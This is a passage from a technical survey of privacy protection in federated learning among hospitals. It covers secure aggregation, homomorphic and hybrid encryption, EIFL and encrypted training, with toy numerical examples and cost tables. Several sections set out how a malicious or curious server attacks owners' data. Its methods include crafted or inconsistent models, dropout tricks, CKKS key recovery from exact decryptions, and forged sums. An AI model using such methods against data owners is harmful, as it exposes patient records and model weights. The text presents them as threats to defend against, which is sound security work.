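Suppose C loses its connection before uploading. The server has 25 + 85, which is 10 modulo 100. A and B release their shares of the two self-masks (35 and 48) and of C's private key. With the private key, the server computes the two masks that C never subtracted, 21 and 64. It subtracts all four masks from 10, modulo 100, and gets 42, the sum of A's and B's updates (12 + 30). C needs a new key pair for the next round because the server now knows C's old private key.

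The self-mask protects C's value if C was only slow. Without self-masks, C's upload would have been 25 − 21 − 64, which is 40. Once A and B have revealed C's pairwise masks, the server can add them back when the late message arrives, and 40 + 21 + 64 gives 25, C's exact value. This can happen without the server breaking any rule, since a delayed message is an ordinary network fault. With the self-mask, the late upload is 23, and adding back 21 and 64 gives 8. The 83 still hides C's value, and A and B will not release it because they have already released C's private key.

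Self-masks alone would not be enough either. The server must learn all of them to unmask the sum, and it could then subtract each one from its owner's upload to reveal the update. In the example, subtracting 35 from A's upload leaves 90, which is 12 still hidden by A's two pairwise masks.

### Two servers, or a single message

According to Emmaka and Tran, this protocol needs about five exchanges per training round, and each client's traffic grows linearly with the number of participants. Most of that growth comes from keys and shares, which are short, while the masked update is hardly longer than the original. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that a thousand users with a million 16-bit values each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. The exchanges are a greater burden on phones than on hospitals, because a phone may drop out at each one.

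With secret sharing between two servers, each owner uploads only once to each server. The owner can send one server a short random seed, which that server expands into its share, so only the other share is as long as the model. If owner C's share reaches the first server but not the second, the servers compare their lists of owners and both leave C out, without having to rebuild any secrets. They must settle on one list per round, because subtracting two totals that differ only by C would reveal C's update. If the two servers collude, they can read every update, whereas in the double-masking protocol the server would need the help of enough owners to reach the threshold.

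Newer protocols keep a single server but ask each owner for only one upload. *DisAgg* (2026) describes one such protocol, One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA), which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou published in 2024. Each client sends a masked update to the server and sends shares of its key to a small committee that the protocol picks at random from the clients. The committee members combine their shares so that the server can remove the total mask. The server can compute the sum once enough clients and committee members have answered, so it need not wait for slow ones. Committee members must also send a message of their own, so "one-shot" applies only to ordinary clients.

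Emmaka and Tran's protocol, Hyb-Agg, hides updates without a committee. Each client encrypts its update under its own key and uses pairwise masks to hide the information that would decrypt it. When the server adds everything up, the masks cancel and only the total becomes readable. The protocol runs in under a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer. The upload is about 12 times the size of the plain update however many clients take part, so a model with 454,922 four-byte weights requires about 22 megabytes instead of 1.8.

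| | What an owner sends in each training round | If an owner drops out | Who could expose an update by colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double masking | Keys and shares for every other owner, then one masked update | The others reveal its pairwise masks | The server and a threshold of owners |
| Two servers | One share to each server | Both servers leave it out | The two servers |
| OPA | One masked update, and key shares for a committee | The sum goes ahead if enough owners and committee members answer | The server and enough of the committee |
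| Hyb-Agg | One encrypted update, about 12 times the plain size | The masks no longer cancel | The server and all the other owners |

Running time is seldom the obstacle for a small group. In *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026), the cryptographic work for a model of 454,922 weights takes less than 0.3 seconds per round on one processor core, excluding advance preparation and assuming that nobody drops out. On a smaller model, one of the paper's constructions took 136 milliseconds, compared with 735 for an earlier protocol, Hi-SAFE. Training in the melanoma study ran for up to 25 days, so even a full second per round would have made little difference. Hospitals can therefore choose a protocol based on whom they trust and how often a member goes offline.

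Diana and colleagues point out that masking individual updates also prevents the server from spotting harmful ones. If hospital C uploads nonsense, by mistake or on purpose, the sum will be wrong and nobody can tell who caused the error.

### What the server still receives

If the protocol works as intended, the server learns only the weighted sum, the record count and the list of participants, as described in the leakage statement for pairwise masks. The server can compute the new global model from these after every round, so hiding the model as well requires an extra layer of protection.

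The sum of the updates can also leak records. When each owner takes a single step, averaging their updates amounts to one step on their pooled batches, so five hospitals with 20 records each give the server the update for a batch of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of the records from batches of that size in several datasets. Secure aggregation hides which hospital a record came from, and the larger batch makes records harder to recover, but pooling five small batches may not be enough to protect them.

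### When the server cheats

Every guarantee so far depends on the server sending all owners the proper model. A malicious server can instead send a *crafted* model, with weights chosen to make the updates reveal more. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the division described above without relying on a neuron that happens to respond to a single record. The server sets several neurons to sort patients along the same line with different cut-offs. If the line were age, one neuron might respond to everybody over 70 and another to everybody over 71. Comparing their gradients isolates the patients in between, and if there is only one, the server recovers that patient's whole record. The server narrows the gaps over several rounds and uses an algebraic test to check whether a gap contains exactly one record. That test matters for tables, where a false patient can look as plausible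 as the 90-year-old in the earlier example. An earlier attack by the same group recovered up to 1,024 images per batch in ten rounds.

Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it sums the owners' gradients neuron by neuron. If a gap contains only one patient from the whole federation, that patient is still alone in the gap after summing. *Aegis* (2026), which proposes a defence for medical federations, notes that such attacks remain feasible under secure aggregation.

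The server can also send the hospitals *inconsistent* models, an attack that Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese described in 2022. The server sends hospital A the real model and sends the other four a model whose neurons never activate, so training leaves its weights unchanged. The server already knows the weights those four return, so it can subtract them from the sum to get A's update. This works even though the masks cancel correctly and the sum is right.

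A third trick exploits the dropout procedure. With five hospitals and a threshold of two, the server could tell A and B that C dropped out and tell D and E that C is still connected. A and B would release C's private key, D and E would release its self-mask, and the server could then read C's update. A threshold of three prevents this if all the hospitals are honest, because two separate groups of three would need six hospitals. If one hospital colludes with the server, it can supply shares to both groups, so the threshold must be four, and the protocol can then tolerate only one dropout.

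Consistency checks protect against a server that sends different information to different owners. In the fourth step above, the owners sign the list of participants and compare signatures before releasing any shares. To check the model, they can compare a digital fingerprint of it over a channel that the server does not control. They can also build the fingerprint into the pairwise masks. If A and B received the same model, both generate the mask 57 and it cancels. If B received a different one, it might generate 91 instead, and the server gets (12 + 57) + (30 − 91), which is 8 modulo 100 instead of 42. The mismatched masks ruin the sum but protect A's update. A fingerprint takes a few dozen bytes, whatever the size of the model. It does not protect against a crafted model that the server sends to everybody.

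To detect a crafted model, the owners must inspect the models they receive. Du and colleagues consider crafted models easy to notice because they often have an unusually large first layer or weights that differ widely from ordinary ones, and they cite work that detects such models by their odd gradients. The sorting attack's many neurons with identical weights and different cut-offs would also be obvious. When Badiya and colleagues ran an older attack with poisoned weights through full federated training, the model failed to learn and the attack recovered nothing, so the owners would have noticed.

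Other manipulations are much harder to detect. One of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attacks leaves the weights at ordinary random values and changes only the biases. In the malicious version of the attribute attack, the server returns a slightly altered copy of the client's own model, partly so that the client does not receive exactly what it sent. The extra layers that Badiya and colleagues used improved the model's accuracy and added 0.016% to its computation, so an owner who checked only for poor performance would not have detected them.

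Larger cohorts help because each number then combines more records. *Aegis* says that, as a rule of thumb, attacks that sort records with a crafted layer work only if the batch has no more records than the layer has neurons. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also found that recovery falls as the batch grows. On a set of small photographs, a malicious server that changed only the biases recovered 90.5% of a batch of 256 but 24.6% of a batch of 1,024. With a sample of similar photographs to tune the biases, it recovered 99.9% and 46.9%. A server that changed nothing recovered 21.5% and 2.7%.

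A thousand phones with 50 records each would put 50,000 records into one step, far more than the thousand neurons in that experiment. Five hospitals with batches of 32 would put in only 160. They could use much larger batches or take many local steps before uploading, though Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test their attack against local steps. A large cohort also gives no protection if the server can suppress the other members' updates by sending out inconsistent models, so even a very large federation should compare model fingerprints before relying on its size.

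## Hiding the trained weights from the aggregating server

Secure aggregation still reveals the new model to the server after every round. Hospitals that regard the model as their property need a server that can combine updates but cannot read the result.

Whether encryption hides the trained weights from the server depends on who holds the decryption key. In *MYSTIKO* (Jayaram, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a cloud service generates a key pair for Paillier homomorphic encryption, hands out the public key and keeps the private one. In the basic version, participants pass an encrypted running total from one to the next, and the cloud decrypts only the final sum. The cloud never sees an individual participant's gradient, but it sees the summed gradient in every round and can compute the trained model from those sums and the starting weights. *PoCoFL* (2026) also uses homomorphic encryption but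 splits the key among three aggregators, which decrypt the total together and publish the next model, so it does not hide the weights either.

### Aggregation under a key the owners hold

Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, move the key to the owners. A round then runs as follows:

1. Before training starts, a key authority, separate from the aggregating server, generates a public and a secret key and gives both to every owner. The server receives only the public settings it needs to compute on ciphertexts.
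2. Each owner trains locally, encrypts its weights and uploads them.
3. The server multiplies each upload by that owner's share of the records (0.4 for hospital A) and adds the results, all in encrypted form.
4. Each owner downloads the encrypted average, decrypts it and trains again.

The owners exchange no masks, so if one drops out, the server averages the others' updates and nobody has to repair anything.

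Most such systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works on fractions and packs thousands of them into one ciphertext. With the settings of Jin and colleagues, a ciphertext holds 4,096 numbers and takes up about 266 kilobytes, roughly 16 times the size of the plain numbers. They measured these costs with three owners:

| Model | Weights | Plain size | Encrypted size | Processing time, plain and encrypted |
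|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 101 | 1.1 KB | 266 KB | 0.001 s and 0.2 s |
| Small neural network | 79,510 | 312 KB | 5.2 MB | 0.01 s and 0.6 s |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.6 million | 98 MB | 1.58 GB | 5 s and 47 s |
| BERT (text) | 109 million | 418 MB | 6.78 GB | 20 s and 137 s |
| Llama 2 (text) | 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB | 417 GB | 40 min and 3.6 h |

The linear model has the worst ratio of encrypted to unencrypted size because its 101 weights use only a small part of one ciphertext, but a hospital can easily upload a quarter of a megabyte. At 15.6 megabytes per second, the speed Jin and colleagues used for traffic between the western United States and northern Europe, an encrypted ResNet-50 takes about 100 seconds to upload instead of 6. The extra time would matter on a phone but hardly matters in a project that trains for days.

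Careless packing can add more overhead than the encryption itself. In *BlindFL*, Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues (2025) encrypted each array of weights separately. A network with 545,546 weights in 10 arrays grew from 2.2 to 59.8 megabytes. Another, with about half as many weights spread over 128 small arrays, grew from 1.2 to 122.7 megabytes, because each array needs at least one ciphertext. Owners can avoid this by joining all the weights into one long list before encrypting, as Jin and colleagues do. After 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits, the first network reached 98.8% accuracy both with and without encryption.

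### How a decrypted CKKS result can expose the key

CKKS decryption gives a slightly wrong answer, and the size of the error depends on the secret key. A toy example modulo 101 shows why this is dangerous. With secret key 7 and ciphertext (96, 37), an owner decrypts by computing 96 + 37 · 7 = 355, which is 52 modulo 101. The true value was 50, and the extra 2 is random error added during encryption to protect the key.

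If the owner now tells the server "52", the server can subtract 96 and get 57 modulo 101. Since 37 times the key must equal 57, the key must be 7. If the server had received 50 instead, it would have calculated the wrong key, 67. In this toy example it could try a few nearby values, but a real key has thousands of unknown numbers and each equation has its own error. The scheme's security depends on these equations being hard to solve, and an exact copy of the decrypted result removes the errors that make them hard.

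Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021, in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. The server can carry it out without deviating from the protocol, so it falls within the honest-but-curious model. In the protocol above, the server normally doesn't see a decrypted result. But if the five hospitals train for 100 rounds under one key and then publish the final weights at full precision, or give them to the same cloud to host, a server that kept the ciphertexts could recover the key from the last average and read all 500 individual updates.

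The usual remedy is *noise flooding*, which adds fresh random noise to a decrypted result before releasing it. The noise must be so wide that nobody can tell whether it is centred on the exact answer, 50, or on the approximate one, 52. This requirement restates the earlier simulation test, since a simulator that knows only the exact answer could then produce the released value. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-checked security proof for noise flooding.

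Each doubling of the flooding noise removes one bit of precision. Federated averaging can tolerate some of this loss. Jin and colleagues found no change in accuracy when they lowered the precision setting from 52 bits to 33, so the noise can be about 500,000 times larger than the original error. Whether that much noise is enough depends on how many results the owners release.

The attack still matters for people who use standard software. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), the OpenFHE library offers noise flooding, but users have to turn it on and first run a pass to estimate the noise. Later work showed that attackers can bypass this defence if users set the noise for one computation and then run a different one. Federated averaging is comparatively easy to protect because the server computes the same weighted sum every time. The 2026 paper runs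 its demonstrations in OpenFHE's default mode and does not claim that they are protected against this attack.

A malicious server can recover the key with even less information. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026), the attacker submits specially crafted ciphertexts and learns only whether the key holder accepts each decrypted result. With the key length that Gronberg and colleagues used, the attacker needs about 28,000 of these reactions to recover a typical key. Owners who automatically report errors to the server should limit how often they do so.

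### One shared key, or a share for each owner

When all owners hold the same secret key, the server can read every update if it obtains one owner's copy. The proof by Jin and colleagues covers an attacker who controls the server or some of the owners, but not both. The server's operator can obtain a key even if every owner is honest. For example, if a hospital backs up its key to storage rented from the aggregating provider, that company holds both the key and the ciphertexts.

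Gronberg and colleagues limit the damage from a stolen key by having a separate key distributor issue a new key pair every round and release the private key only after all the uploads have arrived. A stolen key then exposes every update from one round instead of the whole project, but a key from the last round reveals the finished model. An eavesdropper who has recorded the uploads can decrypt them once the private key is released.

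With a *threshold key*, no owner holds the whole secret. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes a construction in which each party draws its own secret and the parties together publish one public key that corresponds to the sum of the secrets, which nobody ever computes. In the toy example, hospital A could hold 60 and hospital B 48, which add up to 7 modulo 101. To decrypt (96, 37), A computes 37 · 60 ≡ 99 and B computes 37 · 48 ≡ 59. Adding both to 96 gives 254, which is 52 modulo 101, the same result as before.

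These partial results need noise too. Anyone who sees A's 99 and knows the 37 can work out that A's share is 60, so A must add random noise to the 99 before sending it. According to *HE-OFT* (2026), threshold CKKS is insecure without this noise, and adding the recommended amount is expected to make the result less precise.

Threshold keys protect the updates, but they hide the model from the server only if it doesn't receive the partial decryptions. Correia and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, by Ma and others, in which the owners send their decryption shares to the server, which can then add them up and read the total. *HE-OFT* instead has the parties work together to convert the result from the joint key to another key before anyone decrypts it, which lets the owners ensure that only they can read it. One disloyal owner can still pass on the weights, since every owner needs them for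 training. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) avoids this by keeping the weights encrypted even for the owners, who must then train on ciphertexts.

### Hybrid encryption: smaller uploads, more work for the server

*Hybrid homomorphic encryption* avoids the large uploads from owners. An owner encrypts its weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt and produces a ciphertext about as long as the message. It then encrypts that short key homomorphically and sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted key to the server.

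Suppose hospital A's weight is 12 and its cipher turns the symmetric key into the number 57. A uploads 12 + 57 = 69, together with the encrypted key. The server runs the cipher on the encrypted key and gets an encryption of 57, which it can't read. It subtracts this from 69 to get an encryption of 12, then adds up the updates as before.

Correia and colleagues built the first federated system of this kind in 2025. They combined PASTA, a cipher designed to run efficiently under homomorphic encryption, with BFV, a homomorphic scheme that computes exactly on whole numbers. Compared with BFV alone, the combination made each owner's upload more than 2,000 times smaller and cut the owner's computing time per round from 17.9 to 12.5 seconds.

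That factor of 2,000 is due more to the baseline than to hybrid encryption. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) reports a hybrid upload of 1.79 megabytes for a model with only about 8,000 weights. An upload 2,000 times larger would be about 3.6 gigabytes, or 450 kilobytes per weight, which suggests that the baseline gave every weight its own ciphertext. Packed as Jin and colleagues do it, 8,000 weights would fit into two CKKS ciphertexts of about half a megabyte in total, less than the hybrid upload. Nearly all of the 1.79 megabytes is the encrypted key, which is the same size for any model, so the hybrid method saves bandwidth only for larger models.

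The server's work becomes prohibitive for larger models. Converting one owner's 8,000 weights took 1,451 seconds on a rented Google machine, and the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, converting one hospital's ResNet-50 would take about 54 days per round, although many processors could share the work.

The whole numbers in this system also wrap around at 65,537, which limits how many owners can take part. Correia and colleagues rounded each weight to one of 256 levels and multiplied it by the owner's number of training batches, 63, before adding the results from four owners. The possible range is 256 · 63 · 4 = 64,512, which just fits. With a fifth owner it would be 80,640, and some sums could come out wrong. The final model classified 97.4% of digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for a model trained without encryption.

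All the owners in this system share one BFV secret key. Costa and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, explain how one of them could misuse it. If hospital B intercepts hospital A's upload, B can decrypt A's symmetric key with the shared BFV key and then use it to read A's weights. They tested two countermeasures:

- With masking, A adds a secret number to its symmetric key before encrypting it. The server knows the number and subtracts it under encryption, but B doesn't know it. This took the server about a thousandth of a second per owner.
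- With RSA wrapping, A encrypts the already encrypted key a second time, with the server's ordinary public key, so only the server can remove the outer layer. This made A's upload 22% to 31% larger and took the server 12 to 19 seconds per owner.

Both stop an owner from eavesdropping, as a normal encrypted connection between each hospital and the server would. They don't help if the server and an owner collude, because the server holds A's symmetric key encrypted under BFV and every owner can decrypt it. Costa and colleagues assume that the server and owners don't collude, and they name multi-key encryption as future work.

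Nguyen, Khan and colleagues built a second hybrid system in *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), which ends with a CKKS ciphertext. *Presto* (2025) explains that the server runs the cipher in an exact scheme and then converts the result to CKKS. Owners of such a system must be as careful about releasing decrypted results as owners of any other CKKS system. BFV removes its error completely when it decrypts correctly, so the 2021 attack does not carry over to the system of Correia and colleagues.

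### EIFL: the owners remove the masks themselves

EIFL, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, hides the model without homomorphic encryption. It starts from the double-masking protocol and changes who removes the masks.

In the earlier example with three hospitals, the server added the uploads modulo 100 to get 33, then used the owners' self-masks to compute the true sum, 67. In EIFL, the server instead sends 33 to the owners. They encrypt their self-masks under keys that only owners hold, exchange them through the server, and each compute 67. The server cannot decrypt the self-masks, so it cannot compute 67 itself.

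This requires little computation and communication because the owners encrypt only short seeds and shares, whatever the size of the model. With 100 owners and 100,000 weights, hiding the result took each owner an extra 4.2 milliseconds. An earlier scheme called VCD-FL, which turns the whole model into the coefficients of polynomials, took 31 seconds. An EIFL owner spends most of its time on ordinary masking, with about 4 seconds to add the masks and another 4 to remove them. With 20 owners and 80,000 weights, each owner's traffic was about half a megabyte, a tenth of the size of a similar model encrypted with Jin and colleagues' method.

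Accuracy fell somewhat, which Liao and colleagues attribute mainly to rounding the weights to 16 bits. On one set of small photographs, it fell from 79.0% to 78.2%, and training took 168 rounds instead of 152. On handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.4%.

Each owner receives every other owner's symmetric key, so a single disloyal owner can give the server the weights. That owner cannot give the server another owner's update, because the pairwise masks still hide it. In this respect, EIFL is safer than homomorphic encryption under a shared key.

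| Design | What the server could read with one owner's help | If an owner drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared homomorphic key | The weights and every update | The server averages the rest |
| New shared key each round | The same, for each round whose key it gets | The server averages the rest |
| Hybrid encryption, with or without masking or RSA | The weights and every update | The server averages the rest |
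| Threshold key, result readable only by owners | The weights | Decryption works if enough owners remain |
| EIFL | The weights | The others reveal its pairwise masks to each other |

A server that can't read the result could still return a wrong one, so EIFL includes a check. The owners hash the masked sum they received and use the hash to generate a list of random-looking numbers, $V$, with one entry per weight. Each owner multiplies its own weights by the matching entries of $V$, adds up the products and sends the resulting number, masked and signed, to the others. After unmasking the model, each owner does the same calculation with the summed weights. If the server returned the correct sum, the result equals the sum of the owners' numbers.

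Suppose three owners have two weights each, (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), which add up to (6, 7). If $V$ is (5, 3), the owners' numbers are 11, 18 and 22, or 51 in total, and 5 · 6 + 3 · 7 is also 51. If the server changes the sum so that the owners get (7, 7), the fingerprint changes too, and $V$ might become (2, 9). The owners' numbers now add up to 75, but 2 · 7 + 9 · 7 is 77, so the owners notice the change.

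With 100 owners, the check adds only about 8 kilobytes to each owner's traffic. It also needs no secret kept from the server, but this lets the server calculate $V$ for any forged sum before sending it and try forgeries until one passes. The server has to match only the one number that the owners compare, although Liao and colleagues argue that it would have to search through every possible list of weights. If the comparison uses 32-bit arithmetic, about one forgery in four billion passes by chance, and a cloud provider can test that many. Comparing modulo a 128-bit prime would make this search infeasible.

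The printed formulas have a second problem: they generate the masks for the weights and the mask for the check from the same seeds. Suppose the same mask, 57, covers both the first owner's first weight and its check number. The server receives 1 + 57 = 58 and 11 + 57 = 68, and subtracts them to get 10. Since it knows that $V$ is (5, 3), it can work out that five times the first weight plus three times the second, minus the first weight, equals 10. Among small whole numbers, only (1, 2) fits. With 100,000 weights, one such equation per round reveals little, but it would still be wrong to say that the server learns nothing about an individual update. Software that implements EIFL should generate the two masks separately.

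### Encrypting only part of the model

Jin and colleagues proposed *selective encryption* to reduce the overhead of homomorphic encryption. Before training, the owners estimate how strongly each weight's gradient responds to the training data. They encrypt the most sensitive weights and send the rest unencrypted. Encrypting 10% of an image model with 86 million weights reduced the upload from 5.35 gigabytes to 844 megabytes. In their tests, encrypting 10% was enough to stop an early gradient inversion attack on a small image network.

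Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, tested the idea against newer attacks. They assumed one record per update and an attacker who knew the correct label, and asked how much of the gradient an owner would have to encrypt before the reconstructions became poor. The answer depended on how the owner chose what to encrypt:

| Attack | Most sensitive | Largest gradients | Largest weights |
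|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, on two image networks | 30% | 20% | Not enough at any share tested |
| LAMP, on BERT | Not enough at any share tested | 40% | Not enough at any share tested |
| LAMP, on GPT-2 | 60% on one dataset, not enough on the other | 10% | Not enough at any share tested |
| DAGER, on GPT-2 | 0.2% to 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

A stronger attack thus raised the share of the gradient that must be encrypted under Jin and colleagues' own measure from 10% to 30% on the same kind of image network. Encrypting the largest gradients worked best overall and needs no extra computation, because the owner has already calculated them, while estimating sensitivity for GPT-2 took about 45 minutes. When only GPT-2's attention layers were encrypted, 23% of the gradient, LAMP still recovered most of the words. The tests used ten images and five to ten sentences per dataset, so the percentages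 are rough. They also apply only to the attacks tested, and a newer attack can quickly make them too low, just as TIGER overcame the noise that had defeated DAGER.

Selective encryption does not work for hospitals that want to hide the model, because even if they encrypt 30% of BERT, the server can still read about 77 million weights in every round. Gu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the training data, but not whether the model stayed secret. The same objection applies to *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), in which drivers' devices encrypt the large changes and send the small ones unencrypted.

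Jin and colleagues also derive a differential-privacy guarantee for selective encryption, but it applies only if the owners add noise to the weights they leave unencrypted. This noise is optional in their system.

Owners can save bandwidth without showing the server anything. One way is to start from a public model, train only a small add-on, such as the LoRA matrices mentioned earlier, and encrypt the whole add-on. This reduced Jin and colleagues' upload for BERT from 6.78 gigabytes to about 17 megabytes. In Gronberg and colleagues' method, each owner sends a different part of the model, fully encrypted. When each of ten owners sent three of the ten arrays, the upload fell from 59.8 to 17.9 megabytes and accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.5%. However, this method gives the owners less privacy from one another. If only two owners supply an array, each can subtract its own contribution from the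 average and recover the other's, provided it knows how many records each has.

### What existing frameworks offer

Jin and colleagues compared their system with two established frameworks, NVIDIA FLARE and IBM's federated learning library. Both could aggregate homomorphically encrypted updates, but neither supported threshold keys, so one leaked key would expose every owner's updates. FLARE also offered to encrypt only a random part of the model, which leaves the rest readable by the server. FLARE had each owner apply its weighting to its update before encryption, so the server did not have to do a slow multiplication. In their test, FLARE could not finish a round with BERT on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

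The comparison is more than two years old, and both products may have changed. Hospitals should check the current documentation to see which machine creates the secret key, and whether the company that runs the server also runs that machine. The groups of Correia, Costa and Gronberg built their systems on Flower, another popular framework, but each connected an encryption library to it themselves.

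Whichever framework they choose, the hospitals will have to test the model after each round, keep the best version and decide when to stop training. The server usually does this, but it can't without reading the weights.

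## Letting the cloud train without seeing data or weights

In the designs so far, every hospital trains on its own computers and the cloud only combines the results. A hospital without the machines or staff for this may want the cloud to do the training as well, without letting it read the records, the weights or any intermediate results. The cloud can do this by computing on ciphertexts, on secret shares that several parties hold, or on readable data in a part of the processor that the provider's software cannot inspect.

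### Training on ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, but a neural network usually also makes comparisons. The usual activation function, ReLU, passes on a neuron's result only if it is positive, which the server cannot check without reading the result. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) uses the CKKS scheme and replaces ReLU with the polynomial $z^2 + z$, which needs only one multiplication and one addition.

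This polynomial grows quickly, turning 3 into 12 and 30 into 930, so training can diverge if the features are badly scaled. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, tested it on breast cancer data without encryption. The network reached 96.4% accuracy with every feature scaled to a fixed range, but all ten runs diverged with each feature measured in standard deviations from its average. Hospitals would therefore have to agree on the range of each feature before encrypting anything.

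Classifiers also usually end with the softmax function, which needs exponentials and a division. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, because polynomials approximate the sigmoid more easily.

Multiplications are limited too, because each one uses up a *level* of a CKKS ciphertext. When the levels run out, the server has to *bootstrap* the ciphertext, a long calculation that restores some levels without decrypting anything. In Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, a training step uses 8 levels and bootstrapping uses another 16. Bootstrapping takes up to 86% of a step's time.

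To save levels, Pirillo and Colombo give each part of the network its own small classifier, so the error signal does not have to travel back through every layer. Training the smallest network took 190 seconds per step and up to 76 gigabytes of memory, while a network with two hidden layers took 630 seconds per step and up to 181 gigabytes. The number of neurons in a layer hardly affects the time, since the server processes all the numbers packed into a ciphertext together. Accuracy during training on handwritten digits was the same with and without encryption. Pirillo and Colombo then measured accuracy on the other datasets without encryption to save time.

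A graphics card shortens encrypted training considerably. Mihara trained a network of 6,832 parameters on digit images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Ten encrypted passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090, while an earlier version of the program took about 41 hours on an ordinary processor. The model classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. The accuracy is low mainly because there were so few images, as similar networks reach about 95% when trained without encryption on all 60,000. At Mihara's speed, 50 encrypted passes over the full set would take about two days.

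Sander and Eisenbarth (2025), in *SILENZIO*, use another encryption scheme, TFHE. Its bootstrapping can also look up the encrypted value in a table, so the server can compute ReLU without a polynomial. In return, all values must be whole numbers of at most 8 bits. The owner uploads the encrypted records once and can then go offline. Sander and Eisenbarth timed one batch of each training task on a server with two processors and multiplied by the number of batches needed:

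| Task | Weights | Time per batch | Projected training time | Accuracy with Silenzio's method | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,080 | 11.6 hours | 185 hours | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Thyroid cancer recurrence | 976 | 2.7 hours | 19 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 144 | 42 minutes | 47 hours | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Wine varieties | 297 | 1.8 hours | 42 hours | 83.3% | 77.8% |

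The accuracies come from an unencrypted program that makes the same approximations. The test sets are small, so Silenzio's lead on the wine dataset is a difference of two samples out of 36.

The projected times are optimistic because they only cover training up to the batch where test accuracy peaked, which was the 16th for breast cancer. A hospital cannot see the accuracy while the model is encrypted, and running all 25 planned passes (350 batches) would take about 169 days. A system called HETAL, which Sander and Eisenbarth list among earlier work, lets the owner decide when to stop by returning the model's outputs on a validation set after each pass, but the cloud then learns how many passes the training took.

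Bootstrapping does not always take most of the running time. It took 70% of each step on Mihara's GPU but only 39% on the CPU. Silenzio spends nearly all its time on matrix multiplications and very little on activation functions. But those multiplications include many table lookups, each of which is a bootstrapping operation, because Silenzio has to keep breaking large sums into small pieces.

The server can avoid bootstrapping if the owner stays online. In *CryptoTrain* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the owner decrypts the result of each layer, computes the activation function jointly with the server, and encrypts the input for the next layer. Without the paper's optimisations, multiplying ciphertexts together took more than 90% of the training time. The method suits a single owner with a reliable connection. In a federation, whoever took the owner's role would see the weights and everything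 computed from the other hospitals' records.

Training only the last layers reduces the work more than any of the above. Chiang keeps a public image-recognition network fixed and trains only a small network on the features it extracts. The hospitals could run the public network themselves and upload only encrypted features.

Even with everything encrypted, Mihara's server learns the network's architecture, the batch schedule, the training settings and the sequence of operations. It can work out the number of records from the batch schedule. The program that measures accuracy needs the secret key, so it has to run on the owner's machine, and its logs must not reach the server.

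Mihara, like Sander and Eisenbarth, assumes a single key owner. If five hospitals shared one key, a leaked copy would do more damage than in encrypted aggregation, because here the server also holds the encrypted patient records. Sander and Eisenbarth warn that the owner should not give the decrypted model to third parties, because this could leak the key. Decrypted CKKS averages pose the same danger.

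### Encrypted weights, local records

*POSEIDON* (2020) describes a federated system in which the records stay with their owners and only the model is encrypted. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) summarises one of its rounds. The server sends every owner the encrypted weights. Each owner computes a gradient from these weights and its own unencrypted records, so the gradient is also encrypted. The server adds up the encrypted gradients and updates the encrypted weights.

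Part of this work takes less computation than training on encrypted records. Xue and colleagues found that multiplying two ciphertexts takes about seven times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. In POSEIDON, this speedup applies mainly to the first layer, because the inputs to later layers are computed from encrypted weights and so are encrypted too.

*POSEIDON* reports accuracy similar to ordinary training for fully connected and convolutional networks. The model stays encrypted after training and can make predictions while encrypted. No hospital holds readable weights, so a single disloyal one can't pass them to the cloud. However, the hospitals do the heavy computation on ciphertexts, so the scheme doesn't help a hospital that wants to rent computing power.

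### Training on secret shares

Secret sharing needs no bootstrapping, but the parties holding the shares have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Suppose a neuron multiplies a feature, 4, by a weight, 7, and two parties hold shares of both numbers modulo 100. Each party has also received shares of a *Beaver triple* beforehand, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$.

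| | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $x$ | 4 | 71 | 33 |
| Weight $w$ | 7 | 16 | 91 |
| $a$ | 9 | 60 | 49 |
| $b$ | 5 | 33 | 72 |
| $c = ab$ | 45 | 20 | 25 |

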